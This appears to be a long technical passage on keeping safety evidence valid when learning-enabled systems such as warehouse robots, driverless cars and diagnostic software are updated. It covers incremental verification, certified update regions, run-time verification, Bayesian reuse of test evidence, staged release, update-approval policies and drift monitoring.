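Parts that an update leaves unaffected are harder to find in a neural network than in an ordinary program. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out that a change to a program often affects only a small part of it, whereas most network updates alter the weights in one or many layers. They therefore reuse the structure of the old proof to verify the updated network.

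In one typical proof, a verifier shows that a network will still recognise a handwritten digit if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The verifier first calculates a rough limit on what the network can output. If that isn't precise enough to prove the property, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. It keeps splitting until it has proved the property in every case or found an input that breaks it. A network with 512 such neurons could have up to 2⁵¹² cases, so the number the verifier has to check depends heavily on which neurons it picks.

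IVAN, a tool built by Ugare and colleagues, saves the tree of cases from the old proof. When the network changes, it removes splits that helped little and starts from the remaining cases. If it has to split further, it favours neurons that were useful before. It still calculates new limits for the updated network in each case, so it can't approve a bad update just because the old version was sound. In a small example, a fresh proof needed nine of these calculations and IVAN needed three.

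Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on updates that round a network's weights to make it run faster. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16 bits. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than verifying the updated network from scratch.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
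| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Small photographs, standard | 4,852 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Small photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Small photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The largest speedup was 43 times, for a proof that took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. Very easy proofs became slightly slower because IVAN has to store and process the tree. In every network, the speedup was smaller for the coarser rounding. Retraining on new data could change a network more than rounding does, so these figures may be optimistic for a robot that has learned something new. The networks are also small by current standards.

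Sometimes the old proof does not need to be repeated after an update. Suppose it shows that a network's output always stays at least 2 above a safety limit, and that the signals entering the last layer never have a combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) above 10. If an update changes only the last layer, and the combined size of the changes is at most 0.2, the output can fall by at most 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the network is still safe. Ugare and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

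*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes another approach, which directly analyses the difference between two similar networks. Engineers can also reuse work for a new question about the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records combinations of neuron states that cannot occur and skips them in later, narrower questions. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. An engineer could use the method after restricting a robot to fewer conditions, but would need a different one after retraining the network.

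### Updates that keep a proved property

Developers can also calculate in advance which updates would preserve a property, and then allow only those updates during training. The robot described earlier moves at θ₁ + θ₂ on a loading ramp and at θ₁ in a new aisle, and both parameters start at 1. If its ramp speed must stay between 1.8 and 2.2 km/h, developers can guarantee this by keeping each parameter between 0.9 and 1.1. When practice in the aisle pushes θ₁ up to 2, the training software moves it back to 1.1. The ramp speed is then 2.1 km/h, which is acceptable, but the aisle speed has risen only from 1 to 1.1 km/h, and the correct speed there is 2 km/h.

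The square region of permitted parameters is safe but too restrictive. A slanted region could let θ₁ rise as long as θ₂ falls. With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0.2, the robot could then reach 2 km/h in the aisle and 2.2 km/h on the ramp.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a way to find such regions for neural networks. Their software expands a region around the current parameters for as long as it can show that every point inside meets the requirement. Developers can then train with any method and any data, provided they move the parameters back into the region whenever training takes them outside it. The researchers tested the method on digit recognition, on the last layer of the image network ResNet18 and on simple classifiers that use the output of language models. The updated models often performed about as well as models trained with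 standard methods, which offer no guarantee.

The region can still prevent useful learning. In one difficult digit test, the updated network reached only 20% accuracy on the new task. When the researchers had some data from the new task in advance, they could widen the region for the parameters that mattered to it, and accuracy rose to 73% on average. Deep networks are especially hard to update this way because the calculated limits become less precise with every layer, so the early layers may have almost no freedom to change.

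In these tests, the region guarantees only average accuracy on the old task. A vision system could still become less accurate on pedestrians and more accurate on cyclists, or the reverse, unless engineers set separate requirements for each. The average is estimated from a sample, so the researchers add a margin for error, which is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence.

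*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to individual actions in programs that learn by trial and error. The method lists every state in which some action could lead to harm, then finds a region of parameters where the program's most likely action in each of those states is safe. It does this by requiring the safe actions to have a large share of the total probability. If three of four actions are safe, for instance, they must have more than 75% between them. At least one safe action then has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less, so the most likely action is safe.

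They tested this on Frozen Lake, a simple game in which a program crosses a grid without falling into holes. The program learned one lake, then trained on another with holes in different places. After ordinary training on the new lake, only 10% of its runs on the old one were safe. A standard method that discourages changes to important parameters raised this to 60%, and the certified region kept it at 100%. With all three methods, the program reached the goal every time on the new 4 × 4 lake.

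The guarantee doesn't cover the holes in the new lake. Similarly, a warehouse robot trained this way could stay safe in the old aisles but be dangerous in a new one until engineers listed the hazards there. The method also needs a finite list of states and moves, so it doesn't yet apply to a robot whose position and speed vary continuously.

### Verifying a system while it works

In quantitative verification at run time, a system keeps a model of itself, updates the numbers from its own measurements and recalculates whether it meets its requirements. Suppose a warehouse robot must read at least 99% of shelf labels. Its main sensor, a camera, reads 95% of them. When the camera fails, the robot uses a backup scanner with a success rate of 90%. It misses a label only if both sensors fail, so its success rate is

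1 − (1 − 0.95)(1 − 0.90) = 0.995

and it meets the requirement. Then dust settles on the camera and its success rate falls to 0.85. The new result is

1 − (1 − 0.85)(1 − 0.90) = 0.985

which is too low, so the robot must reconfigure. If driving past the shelves more slowly would raise the camera's rate to 0.93, the total would be 0.993 and the robot could keep working at the lower speed. If no setting reaches 0.99, it should stop and ask for help.

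A fixed alarm on the camera would be less useful, because the rate the camera must reach depends on the scanner. The camera must reach 0.90 if the scanner is at 0.90, but only 0.80 if the scanner is at 0.95.

For a larger system, Gerasimou and Zhao describe how engineers can derive the formula in advance, when they have plenty of computing time. The system then only has to insert new numbers. Those numbers have to be right, and Gerasimou and Zhao warn that outdated ones lead to bad decisions about how to adapt. The robot can estimate its camera's success rate by combining an earlier estimate with new readings:

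new estimate = (n₀p₀ + s)/(n₀ + n)

Here p₀ is the earlier estimate, n₀ is the number of readings it counts for, and s is the number of successes in n new readings. Suppose p₀ is 0.95 and n₀ is 200. The camera then gets dusty and reads only 85 of the next 100 labels. The new estimate is 275/300, or about 0.917, which gives a total of about 0.992. The robot carries on although its true success rate is 0.985. At this rate, the estimate falls to 0.90 after 200 readings with the dusty camera.

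If n₀ were 20, the estimate would get there in 20 readings, but a few unlucky readings could then trigger a change that the robot doesn't need. Even with a clean camera, the estimate would have about a 10% chance of falling below 0.90 at some point in the first 20 readings.

Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, helps engineers choose the starting values. Experts may not know how often a fruit-picking robot fails at a particular step, but they may know that it succeeded in 80% of its last 200 missions and took 4.75 seconds on average. EPIK searches for step-by-step probabilities that fit such observations, which engineers can then use to predict unrecorded quantities, such as energy use. However, different probabilities can fit the same success rate. Without retries, a robot that always positions itself correctly but fails at 20% of picks succeeds as often as one that misses its position 20%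 of the time but never fails at a pick. Only the first robot uses its arm on every mission, so their energy use would differ.

### An underwater vehicle that checks 147 configurations

In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) built run-time verification into the controller of a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle has three sensors that measure the same property of the water. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 m, and the sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. The controller can choose among 147 configurations, made up of 21 speeds and 7 combinations of sensors.

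In one scenario, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then slows to one a second. The vehicle takes about 3.6 seconds to cover 10 m, so the two sensors can take only about 18 measurements in that distance, which is too few even if all are accurate. The controller checks all 147 configurations, discards those that break a requirement, and ranks the rest with a formula that combines energy use and travel time. It then switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, and raises the speed to 3.2 m/s. Sensors 1 and 2 together take nine measurements a second, or about 28 in 10 m, so the vehicle can travel faster and still collect enough data.

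Leahy and colleagues use a car with weakening brakes to illustrate the limits of an ordinary monitor. It can detect that the car slows down less quickly than it should, but it can't determine on its own whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

If the vehicle's controller finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, it must reduce the speed to zero. Calinescu and colleagues used the model checker UPPAAL to verify a model of the controller against this rule. They could do this before deployment because the rule applies to every configuration, whatever the state of the sensors. The controller checks the other requirements at run time, when the current measurement rates are known. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a vehicle that collects data, though an aircraft in flight would need a different one. At its top speed of 5 m/s,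 the vehicle could still travel 10 m before the time limit expires.

### Large models, vague requirements and outdated assumptions

Checking every configuration becomes impractical as the number of services and options grows. Calinescu and colleagues also tested a currency-trading system that uses six online services with two options for each, which gives 64 configurations. A system with 20 services and three options for each would have about 3.5 billion, and checking them all at one millisecond each would take 40 days. The controller could instead check only some of them, but if none of those were suitable, a suitable one might still exist among the rest.

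Many important requirements are also hard to turn into formulas. Leahy and colleagues point out that people expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but "reasonable" is very difficult to define for a machine. Even following a rule such as stopping 10 feet from a pedestrian depends on what the system detects, how it decides and how it brakes. Engineers usually model these differently, and a proof about one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Chance and colleagues add that engineers lack mature ways to measure qualities such as fairness. For example, nobody could prove that the customer-service agent treats requests fairly without first defining what counts as a justified refund.

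A model's structure can also be wrong even when every number in it is right. The calculation for the label-reading robot assumes that the scanner reads labels the camera has missed as reliably as other labels. Suppose the scanner can read only 60% of the labels the camera misses, because many of them are torn. The robot's true success rate is then 1 − 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.98, even though the camera still reads 95% of all labels and the scanner 90%. The robot could detect the error by counting its overall failures, which would be about 20 labels in 1,000 instead of the expected 5.

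The engineers could not tell from the count what had gone wrong. The model may have been wrong from the start because the labels had always been this badly torn, or the robot may have moved to a part of the warehouse with conditions it was never meant to handle. Leahy and colleagues say that engineers still need methods to tell these cases apart. In the first case, the engineers would correct the model. In the second, they might have to keep the robot out of that part of the warehouse.

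## How much test evidence survives a change

Counting real failures exposed the error in the label-reading robot's model. Validation relies on such counts, but serious failures are rare, so engineers often have to judge a system from a record that contains none. Suppose a robot has a probability p of hitting someone on any one trip. The chance that it completes n trips without a collision is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

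which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trips without a collision, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the collision rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 clean trips, the bound is one collision in 1,000 trips.

Road vehicles need far more evidence. To show a rate below one event per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without an event. If one event happens, the requirement rises to about 474 million. A RAND Corporation study applied this method to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe.

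These calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, and an update breaks that assumption. It isn't always obvious what counts as an update. For a service built on a language model, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts changes to the instructions, filters, stored documents and routing, as well as to the model's weights. It recommends stating, with any reliability claim, the version, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment.

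### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that assessors usually either keep or discard all the old evidence after a change. If a company released a new version every month and discarded the old evidence each time, it would need 300 million new miles of evidence a month. Keeping all the evidence would mean assuming that no update ever did any harm.

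There is a simple way to carry over part of the evidence. If the old version meets a target and the new version is no worse, the new version meets it too. The new version can therefore miss the target only if the old one did or the change made things worse:

P(new misses target) ≤ P(old misses target) + P(new is worse than old)

If the doubt about the old version is 5% and the doubt about the change is 10%, the total doubt is at most 15%. Driving the old version more might cut the doubt about it to 1%, but the total could still be as high as 11%. Once the old version has a good record, the developer gains more by studying the change than by driving the old version further.

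A change that looks like an improvement can still leave a lot of doubt about safety. Suppose a car's learned controller makes 100 dangerous errors per million trips and a separate safety monitor catches 99 of them, leaving one accident. After retraining, the controller makes only 20 errors, but five are of a kind the monitor misses, so the car now has five accidents per million trips instead of one.

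The 5% in this sum also differs from the 5% in the 3/n rule. Under that rule, a system with a rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. The chance that a system with a clean record has a rate above the bound can be higher. Suppose that, of 100 designs, ten are very safe and 90 just miss the target. All ten safe designs would probably complete the 300 million miles without an event, and so would four or five of the others. About 31% of the designs with clean records would then miss the target. To use the sum, an assessor needs some idea, before the test, of how likely the system is to be safe.

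### Conservative Bayesian methods

Bayesian statistics combines prior beliefs with test results, but it normally requires a complete curve giving the probability of every possible failure rate. Assessors rarely have evidence for such a curve, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the curve's shape. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and others developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable curve that fits those beliefs.

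Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to driverless cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal far stricter than the required rate p. In the worst case, the rest of the probability lies just above p, where bad cars are hardest to expose. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the requirement is then approximately

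θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The table shows how many miles it takes to be 95% confident that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The goal is a death rate one-hundredth of theirs. The last three rows concern an update to a car for which confidence began at 90% and which has already driven 69 million miles without a death.

| Belief before testing | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
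| 90% confident that the first version meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the first version meets the goal | 476 million |
| Certain that the update is no worse | None |
| 99% confident that the update is no worse | 19 million |
| 80% confident that the update is no worse | 170 million |

If the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the update is worse than the original, making up for that doubt takes 19 million miles of driving. At 20%, the update needs more miles than the original did, because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in the original but knows only that the update is probably no worse.

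The prior confidence must come from evidence other than the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning, and checking how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved sound. Even with such evidence, 90% confidence that an untested car will cause a hundred times fewer deaths than human drivers seems hard to justify. The method is more practical for modest targets. For a farm vehicle allowed one failure in 1,000 miles, strong prior evidence reduces the test from about 3,000 miles to fewer than 1,000.

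*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains why more good results from the old version can sometimes lower confidence in the new one. An assessor who is 90% sure that an update is no worse leaves open a 10% possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is not. A very long record without failures makes it more likely that the old version is almost perfect, and so makes this possibility more likely too. In one of the paper's examples, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then falls.

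The problem disappears if the assessor can say that the update is probably no worse than the old version, however good the old version was. This is reasonable when engineers keep the old system and add an independent monitor that cannot introduce new failures. It is harder to defend for a retrained network, which may fail where the old one did not. Even with this stronger assumption, evidence about the old version cannot raise confidence in the new one above the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm. An assessor who is 90% sure of that has to test the new version to get beyond 90%.

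A few tests of a replacement system can greatly lower its worst-case expected failure rate. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who is 99% sure that an old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. Before the replacement is tested, its worst-case expected failure rate is 11%. The rate falls to 0.5% after ten successful tests and to about 0.1% after 1,000. More tests hardly lower it, because the assessor has given no grounds for believing that either system is better than one failure in 1,000.

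Littlewood and colleagues also warn against applying the old system's probabilities to the new one, a shortcut that looks cautious. Suppose the old system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.1% of demands, and the new one passes 1,000 tests. A system with a 1% failure rate would almost never pass them all, so the shortcut gives an expected failure rate of 0.100%. But suppose the new system's higher possible rate is 0.2% instead of 1%. A system with that rate would pass all the tests about 14% of the time, so the tests don't rule it out, and the expected rate is 0.127%. The shortcut is too optimistic because testing is less likely to reveal a moderately bad system than a very bad one.

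Old evidence can also keep part of its value when the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and must now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 9% of the new driving, compared with 14% before, so the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and the researchers leave updates to future work, so a developer can't use this ratio for a new version.

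Such calculations need detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. In the paper's invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A coarser log would record only the total of four failures, so an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that conclusions from such coarse logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A log that doesn't record the software version creates a similar problem after an update.

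### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities and publishes its crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The comparison adjusts for where in each city the cars drive and for injuries that human drivers don't report, and it excludes freeways.

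This is the company's own analysis, but it uses public crash reports, so other researchers can repeat it. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles. It counted crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have reported them to the police, and found a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

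Many versions of the software drove the 271 million miles. Waymo combines their miles because separating them by version would make the results less certain, and notes that researchers also combine data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Newer versions account for more of the miles because the fleet now drives more.

Combining crash data from different software versions can hide a version that crashes more often. Suppose the fleet drives 260 million miles with 0.65 injury crashes per million, and then a new version with twice that rate drives 10 million. The combined rate rises only to 0.67. Someone who looked at the new version alone would find about 13 injury crashes instead of the expected six or seven, which would be enough to raise an alarm. But they could not detect a doubling in serious-injury crashes this way, because 10 million miles would produce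 only about 0.2 of them, compared with about 0.1 at the rate in Waymo's data.

Evidence about deaths is even harder to accumulate. Waymo does not report them separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Even if a single version had driven all 271 million miles without a death, it would have fallen just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation.

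Waymo assesses each new version before release and uses the crash data as a later check on that process. It does not use the mileage to decide whether a release is safe enough. This is sensible, because a record of many approved versions with few serious crashes justifies some confidence in the process, especially for further updates of the same kind. The record justifies less confidence when the change is a large redesign or a new type of road, since it contains few similar changes.

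### Simulation

Because fatal crashes are rare, Waymo has also reconstructed past ones in simulation. It took crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can rerun such tests on every new version of the software.

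But the test must stay the same when it is repeated. Many developers simulate driving with game engines, and a study listed by the TAS Functionality Node found that these engines seldom behave identically between runs. If an old version crashes in three of 1,000 runs and a new one in five, the difference may come from the simulator. The study offers a method for finding the settings at which this variation is small enough to ignore.

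A simulation can also be perfectly repeatable and still differ from the real machine. In the Bristol wind-tunnel experiments, two of the three learned pitch controllers did well on the unaltered model aircraft, so an assessor would have had little reason to prefer either based on that test. Only the controller trained on many randomly varied simulations kept its performance after the researchers altered the aircraft.

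Passing the same test was therefore a good guide to how one controller would perform on the altered aircraft, but a poor guide for the other. An assessor who expects an aircraft to wear with use or to carry different loads should ask for tests on deliberately altered versions before release. If a controller works with the elevator at 80%, 100% and 120% of its normal effect, a later loss of 10% is less worrying.

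### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but the old one stays in control. Engineers record what the new version would have done and compare the two. The new version can make a wrong decision only where the old one is also wrong or the two disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

If the two versions agree on every one of 30,000 decisions, the 3/n rule puts the rate of disagreement below one in 10,000. When they disagree, engineers can review those cases to find out which version was right, which takes far less work than reviewing every decision.

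In a silent trial, engineers can't always tell which version was right, because nobody sees the results of the new version's choices. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with monitors that intervene. If a car brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users. A silent trial can also miss errors that build up. If the new version steers slightly too far left, the old one still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the new version never has to recover from its own mistakes.

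The new version eventually has to take control, and developers can limit the harm by installing it on a few machines first. If an update made warehouse robots injure someone once in 20,000 trips on average, a fleet of 1,000 robots making 100 trips each per day would cause about five injuries on the first day. If only ten robots received the update, the first injury would happen after about 20 days on average, giving the developer a chance to notice near misses before then.

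*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a method for deciding how quickly to expand operation, using the safe operation so far to justify each increase while keeping the risk acceptable. The 3/n rule gives a rough idea of how this works. After n trips without an injury, the next m trips should cause at most about 3m/n injuries. To keep that number no higher than 0.3, an operator can add at most a tenth of the trips completed so far at each stage. Growing from 1,000 trips to a million would take 73 stages.

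Frequent updates undermine this approach. If a new version arrives every month and the count restarts each time, no version may ever get past the early stages. If the count continues, the developer is assuming that every update is harmless.

### When small losses add up

Doubts about successive updates add up in the same way as doubts about a single change. If the first version has a 5% chance of missing its target and each of 12 monthly updates has a 2% chance of making the system worse, the upper bound on the chance that the current version misses its target is 29% after a year. The developer can lower this bound only by collecting new evidence about the current version.

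Performance can decline even when every update passes its test. If the test allows each version to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten approvals can reduce accuracy from 95% to 85%. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". It can happen when they compare each new drug with the most recently approved one and accept it if it is not much worse.

Useless updates can also pass by chance, as a test at the 5% level passes one in 20 of them. A company that submits 20 useless updates will therefore get one approved on average, and has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

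Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied both problems for diagnostic software. They wanted rules that could approve updates automatically under a plan the regulator had already accepted. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

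A developer can meet this rule every time and still make the software worse. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Software that starts at 79% on both would have 76.5% and 80.25% after one update, and 77.75% on both after two. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures.

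If every update is compared only with the first version, a later update can undo earlier improvements. For example, if updates raise sensitivity from 70% to 80%, a later one could lower it to 71% and still beat the first version. Feng and colleagues therefore require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The test starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure.

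Their policy also gives the developer an error budget. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 steps had to stay below 0.2. Each test uses part of the budget, which the developer gets back when the test leaves the window. If the developer proposed an update at every step and divided the budget equally among the tests, each test would have a significance level of roughly 1% instead of 5%. A second policy adds to the budget when an update proves better than the previous benchmark on every measure. A developer can't increase the budget by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

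The table shows average sensitivity over 50 runs of three simulations. In the first, updates traded one measure for the other as described above. In the second, they improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. In the third, the developer retrained the software as more data arrived.

| Approval policy | Trade-offs, at the end | Ups and downs, at the end | Growing data, at the end | Growing data, average over time |
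|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 84.5% |
| Error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 82.5% |
| Error budget with rewards | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 82.5% |

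In the first simulation, comparing each update with the latest version lowered sensitivity by about 7 points and specificity by a similar amount. Comparing with the first version worked there but did badly in the second simulation, where it approved more than 40 versions, many of them worse than earlier ones. The two policies with error budgets did well in both. But when nearly every update was an improvement (last column), approving everything gave patients much better software on average than the error-budget policies did while the data were growing, although all the policies that allowed updates ended at about the same level.

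The first simulation was designed to cause bio-creep, so it can't show how often real developers would cause it. The error budgets also work only if the ranking of the versions stays fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues simulated patients who changed so much that different versions were better at different times, the policy with an error budget ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the unchanged first version. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic policy.

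Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, developed a later method for data that change over time. It tries many approval policies, from cautious to optimistic, rather than choosing one in advance, and gives more weight to those that would have made fewer errors so far. In a simple version, a policy whose total loss is 2 points lower than another's gets about seven times its weight. If the data are stable, optimistic policies gain weight and the method approves good updates quickly. If performance often drops, cautious policies come to outweigh them.

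The software can also abstain and leave a case to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss. If that loss is 0.10 on a scale where the worst error counts as 1, and the developer allows a margin of 0.02, the method keeps the average loss at or below 0.12. This guarantee holds only if the data change gradually, within a limit set in advance. It covers the average over the whole period, so the loss in a single month can still be higher. Feng found that, in simulations and on real data, the method learned to abstain more when drops in performance were common.

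The method needs correct answers for a fresh sample of cases at every step. A hospital may have to wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and by then its patient population may have changed again. Abstaining works only where someone else can take over, as a radiologist can with a difficult scan.

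## Monitoring in operation and keeping the safety argument current

Even when correct answers arrive late, a running system produces other signs that it or its surroundings have changed. Chance and colleagues recommend that engineers monitor any system with evolving functionality so they notice if it drifts into an untrustworthy state.

Unusual input is often the earliest sign. If packers switch from yellow vests to grey ones, the warehouse robot's camera images will differ from the ones in its training data. Software can detect this by comparing colours, without checking whether the robot recognised anyone. But the robot may still recognise people in grey vests, or it may start missing people in images that look normal. A fall in performance is more direct evidence, but measuring it requires comparing the robot's output with correct answers, for instance from a ceiling camera that records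 where people were.

Engineers can also monitor the assumptions behind a safety claim. If they assumed a dry floor when calculating the robot's braking distance, the robot can measure how much its wheels slip.

Near misses can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a fleet's robots hit someone once a year, and pass within 20 cm of a packer 100 times for every collision. With about two near misses a week, a doubling would become clear within a couple of months, whereas a doubling in collisions would take years to confirm. The ratio can change, though. After an update, robots might steer more precisely and pass closer to people without hitting them more often.

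### A test for gradual decline

Suppose that during validation the robot first detected people at an average distance of 4 m, and that the daily average varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Engineers want to know if the average falls to 3.9 m. A single bad day is weak evidence, so they can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 3.95 − dₜ)

Here dₜ is the average distance on day t, and 3.95 m is halfway between the two averages they want to tell apart. While the robot is healthy, the sum tends to fall back to zero. It can't go below zero, so a good month doesn't delay detection of a later decline. If the average drops to 3.9 m, the sum grows by about 5 cm a day until it passes a threshold and triggers an alarm.

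The table shows approximate results for four thresholds, assuming that the daily averages are independent and follow a normal distribution.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms, one robot | Time between false alarms, 100 robots | Delay in detecting a fall to 3.9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 4 months | 1 day | 6 days |
| 0.4 m | 11 months | 3 days | 8 days |
| 0.5 m | 2.6 years | 9 days | 10 days |
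| 0.8 m | 52 years | 6 months | 16 days |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 m to 0.8 m makes false alarms about 160 times rarer but adds ten days to the detection delay. This is probably worthwhile for a large fleet, because staff who get a false alarm every day will soon ignore all alarms. A simpler rule that raises an alarm on any day when the average is below 3.7 m would give each robot a false alarm about every two years but take 44 days to detect the same decline.

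A flawed measurement can make the test misleading. Suppose the average counts only people the robot eventually detects, and the software stops recognising kneeling packers, whom it used to detect late. Their short detection distances would drop out of the average, so the average would rise and the test would show an improvement.

### Faults that robots detect in themselves

A robot can also use its own measurements to look for faults. *Towards Fault Mitigation in a Robot Swarm Using Neuroevolution* (Lee and Hauert, 2023) reports how well 15 onboard measurements separate faulty robots from normal ones. Lee and Hauert simulated ten robots that wander at random around a 5 m by 5 m warehouse, pick up boxes and deliver them. A score of 0 means a measurement can't separate the two groups, and 1 is the highest possible score. The table shows three of the measurements and the best score among all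 15.

| Fault | Speed | Boxes delivered | Objects in camera range | Best of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot move | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Moves at 10% of top speed | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Moves at 50% of top speed | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Cannot lift boxes | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Cannot put boxes down | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Cameras around its edge fail | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

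No single measurement reveals every fault. Robots whose edge cameras had failed delivered about as many boxes as healthy ones, so a manager who tracked only deliveries would miss the failure. Each fault has its own pattern of scores, which could help a robot identify a fault as well as detect it.

The half-speed robot is the hardest to detect, but in this task the swarm performs better if that robot is left alone, since it still delivers some boxes. Lee and Hauert tried six responses to faults, including freezing the faulty robots and removing them, and every one made a swarm with half-speed robots perform worse. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), which proposes predicting faults before robots fail, cites earlier research in which partly failed robots significantly harmed a swarm by influencing the others. The results probably differ because the robots depend on one another to different degrees.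 In Lee and Hauert's second task, four robots carry a box together at the speed of the slowest, so one half-speed robot would slow down three healthy ones. An update that introduced shared lifting would therefore turn a fault best left alone into a serious one, and engineers would have to choose their alarms again.

These scores come from simulation, so they are more useful as a list of measurements to try on real robots, as the TAS Functionality Node later did, than as detection rates. Speed should carry over to real robots more easily than the number of objects the cameras detect, because a robot that cannot move has a speed of zero in any warehouse, while the object count depends on lighting, dirt and clutter that the simulator may leave out.

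Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, tested a method in which robots learn to tell normal behaviour from faulty behaviour by observing one another. Seven real robots reliably detected hardware faults in other members of the swarm, even when the swarm's behaviour changed during operation. The method suits systems whose functions change because it judges each robot against the group's current behaviour. It would presumably fail if every robot developed the same fault at once, as could happen after a bad update.

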